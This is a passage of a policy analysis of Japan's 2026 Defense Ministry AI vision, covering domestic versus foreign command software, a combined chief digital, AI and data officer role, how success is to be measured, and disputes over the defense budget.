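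The 2025 R&D guidelines did not settle what companies must disclose about their training data and algorithms, and press accounts of the new text do not report an answer.

### Independence without buying only Japanese

The ministry wrote that officials should compare products on performance, safety and continuity of supply, and should not choose one merely because it is Japanese or foreign. It said the autonomy it seeks does not mean making everything in Japan.

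This is looser than the position the Defense Science and Technology Board took in its April report, where it advised that Japan develop and manage its command-and-control software itself. The board was more flexible about cheap drones, for which it favored Japanese production but also wanted several supply routes from allies.

Others in and around the government hold views closer to the board's on command systems. Jiji Press reported that the Japanese AI the government was considering in August would sit at the core of the SDF's system. 世界日報 quoted minutes of a June meeting in which a member of the government's expert panel on the security documents called domestic command systems extremely important for control over data. The panel also heard that Japan needs digital autonomy even from the United States. Two days before the ministry published its text, a meeting of the ruling LDP confirmed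 that the revised security documents should thoroughly establish "data sovereignty" and "AI sovereignty".

The ministry can accept most of this, because it declined only to make nationality the test for every system and did not rule out a domestic core for the most sensitive ones. Practical reasons probably mattered a lot in that decision, since the JJOC's system is to start from foreign technology.

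Buying from a Japanese company would not guarantee independence. If the company kept the ministry's data in its own format and only it could repair its program, the ministry would depend on it as much as on an American supplier. But the contract terms above would help little if a foreign government banned the export of updates in a crisis. This risk is the best argument for the board's advice on command systems, where even a few days without updates could be disastrous.

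The ministry also wants Japanese and American AI for situational awareness and decision support to work together more closely. Earlier in the year, Koizumi told the ministry's leaders to help the two countries' forces operate together better and to improve Japan's command arrangements in step with the upgrade of US forces in Japan, according to the ministry. Under the new text, Japan is to keep its own power to decide and to manage critical data, The Straits Times reported.

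These aims are compatible as long as the two sides share data formats, even if they use different programs. A Japanese headquarters can send a ship's position to an American one that runs different software. Separate programs are also less likely to make the same mistake. If both headquarters use one program and it mistakes a ferry for a warship, the Americans' agreement will look like independent confirmation even though it comes from the same error.

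### One official with three jobs

The ministry's chief digital officer will also become its chief AI officer and chief data officer. A new organization under this official will manage data for the whole ministry. In 2024 the ministry gave the digital and data roles to the head of the Bureau of Defense Buildup Planning. Unless it has moved the digital role since, the bureau head will now take on the AI role as well.

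Combining the jobs could settle some disputes faster. If an AI team wants radar recordings but the unit that owns them refuses and the network has no room for them, one person can now decide all three matters. The arrangement partly meets the LDP's request in May for one office with clear authority over data, but the ministry left the new organization's structure and powers for a separate decision. Unless the official has the power to overrule a service, they can only ask for the recordings.

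Press accounts of the new text also do not explain what will happen to the team that Koizumi praised in June for bringing AI into the ministry's daily work, or how it will relate to the chief AI officer. The ministry named the team's leader as Yoshida.

### Judging results

The ministry wrote that it would judge success by whether the three shifts happen in real missions and work, not by how many AI systems it introduces. In its 2025 budget review, it had instead counted projects, trainees and consultations. The new measures include the quality and speed of decisions, the safety and workload of personnel, total cost, and whether units adopt the software. Officials are to compare the work before and after introducing AI, decide at set points whether to continue, expand, change or end each project, and record what they learn from failures.

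For some projects, little time is left to measure performance before the change. The Mitsubishi Heavy command software, for example, is due to enter use in March 2027. If nobody measures this winter how long headquarters take to reach decisions and how good those decisions are, the ministry will have nothing to compare the software with.

Before-and-after figures can also mislead. An air base might start using AI to forecast its need for spare parts and see the number of grounded aircraft fall from ten to six. But if the ministry was also buying more parts during that time, the number might have fallen without AI. A fairer test would give the software to some bases a year before the others, keep the parts budget the same for both groups, and compare their results.

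### The execution plan and the money

The Defense AI Vision contains no budgets and no deadlines for introducing particular systems. The ministry left these to the execution plan, which is to give each priority project an organization to carry it out, a responsible official, a schedule, resources, measures of success and review dates.

On the missing details, Koizumi said the ministry would turn its published vision into actual projects, beginning early with whatever was ready. The data inventory is an obvious candidate to start with, since it needs staff time more than new equipment. The ministry does not appear to have published the plan, or a date for it, by 5 December.

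The security documents were nearly finished by then. The government expected its expert panel to report on 7 December and planned a Cabinet decision for mid to late December, according to Segye Ilbo (2026), a South Korean newspaper. 联合早报 gave 15 December as the target, and the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026) gave 18 December. The government reportedly wants Japan to rank third in AI, behind the United States and China. 世界日報 argued that this would be impossible without more defense spending.

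The size of the increase in defense spending was still in dispute. The current five-year program totals about 43 trillion yen. Segye Ilbo reported that the Defense Ministry had asked for as much as 80 trillion for the next one, the Finance Ministry had offered around 55 trillion, and the argument now centered on about 60 trillion. Drones and AI are among the reasons for the increase, but they compete with ammunition, missiles and fuel for funding. On 1 December Koizumi said he would seek the largest increase he could get.

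Some of the money for AI may not go to the Defense Ministry. 産経新聞's *＜独自＞安保関連費、エネルギーなど12分野へ拡充* reports that the government plans to expand "security-related" spending outside the defense budget from four areas to 12, adding AI among others. The government is also considering a target of 3 percent of gross domestic product for defense and related spending combined. Related spending was about 1.8 trillion of the 10.6 trillion yen total in fiscal 2026, according to El Balad (2026), an Egyptian news site relaying The Japan Times. The Finance Ministry wants to raise the combined total while restraining the defense part, and some in the LDP fear that this will leave the forces underfunded.

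Civilian research on Japanese language models might give the ministry a domestic product that it could not afford to develop alone. But the government could count a civilian AI project towards the 3 percent even if the forces never use it. Most of the AI projects in the ministry's request for fiscal 2027 still had no amount attached in early December, so the ministry could not yet say what it would be able to fund under the execution plan.
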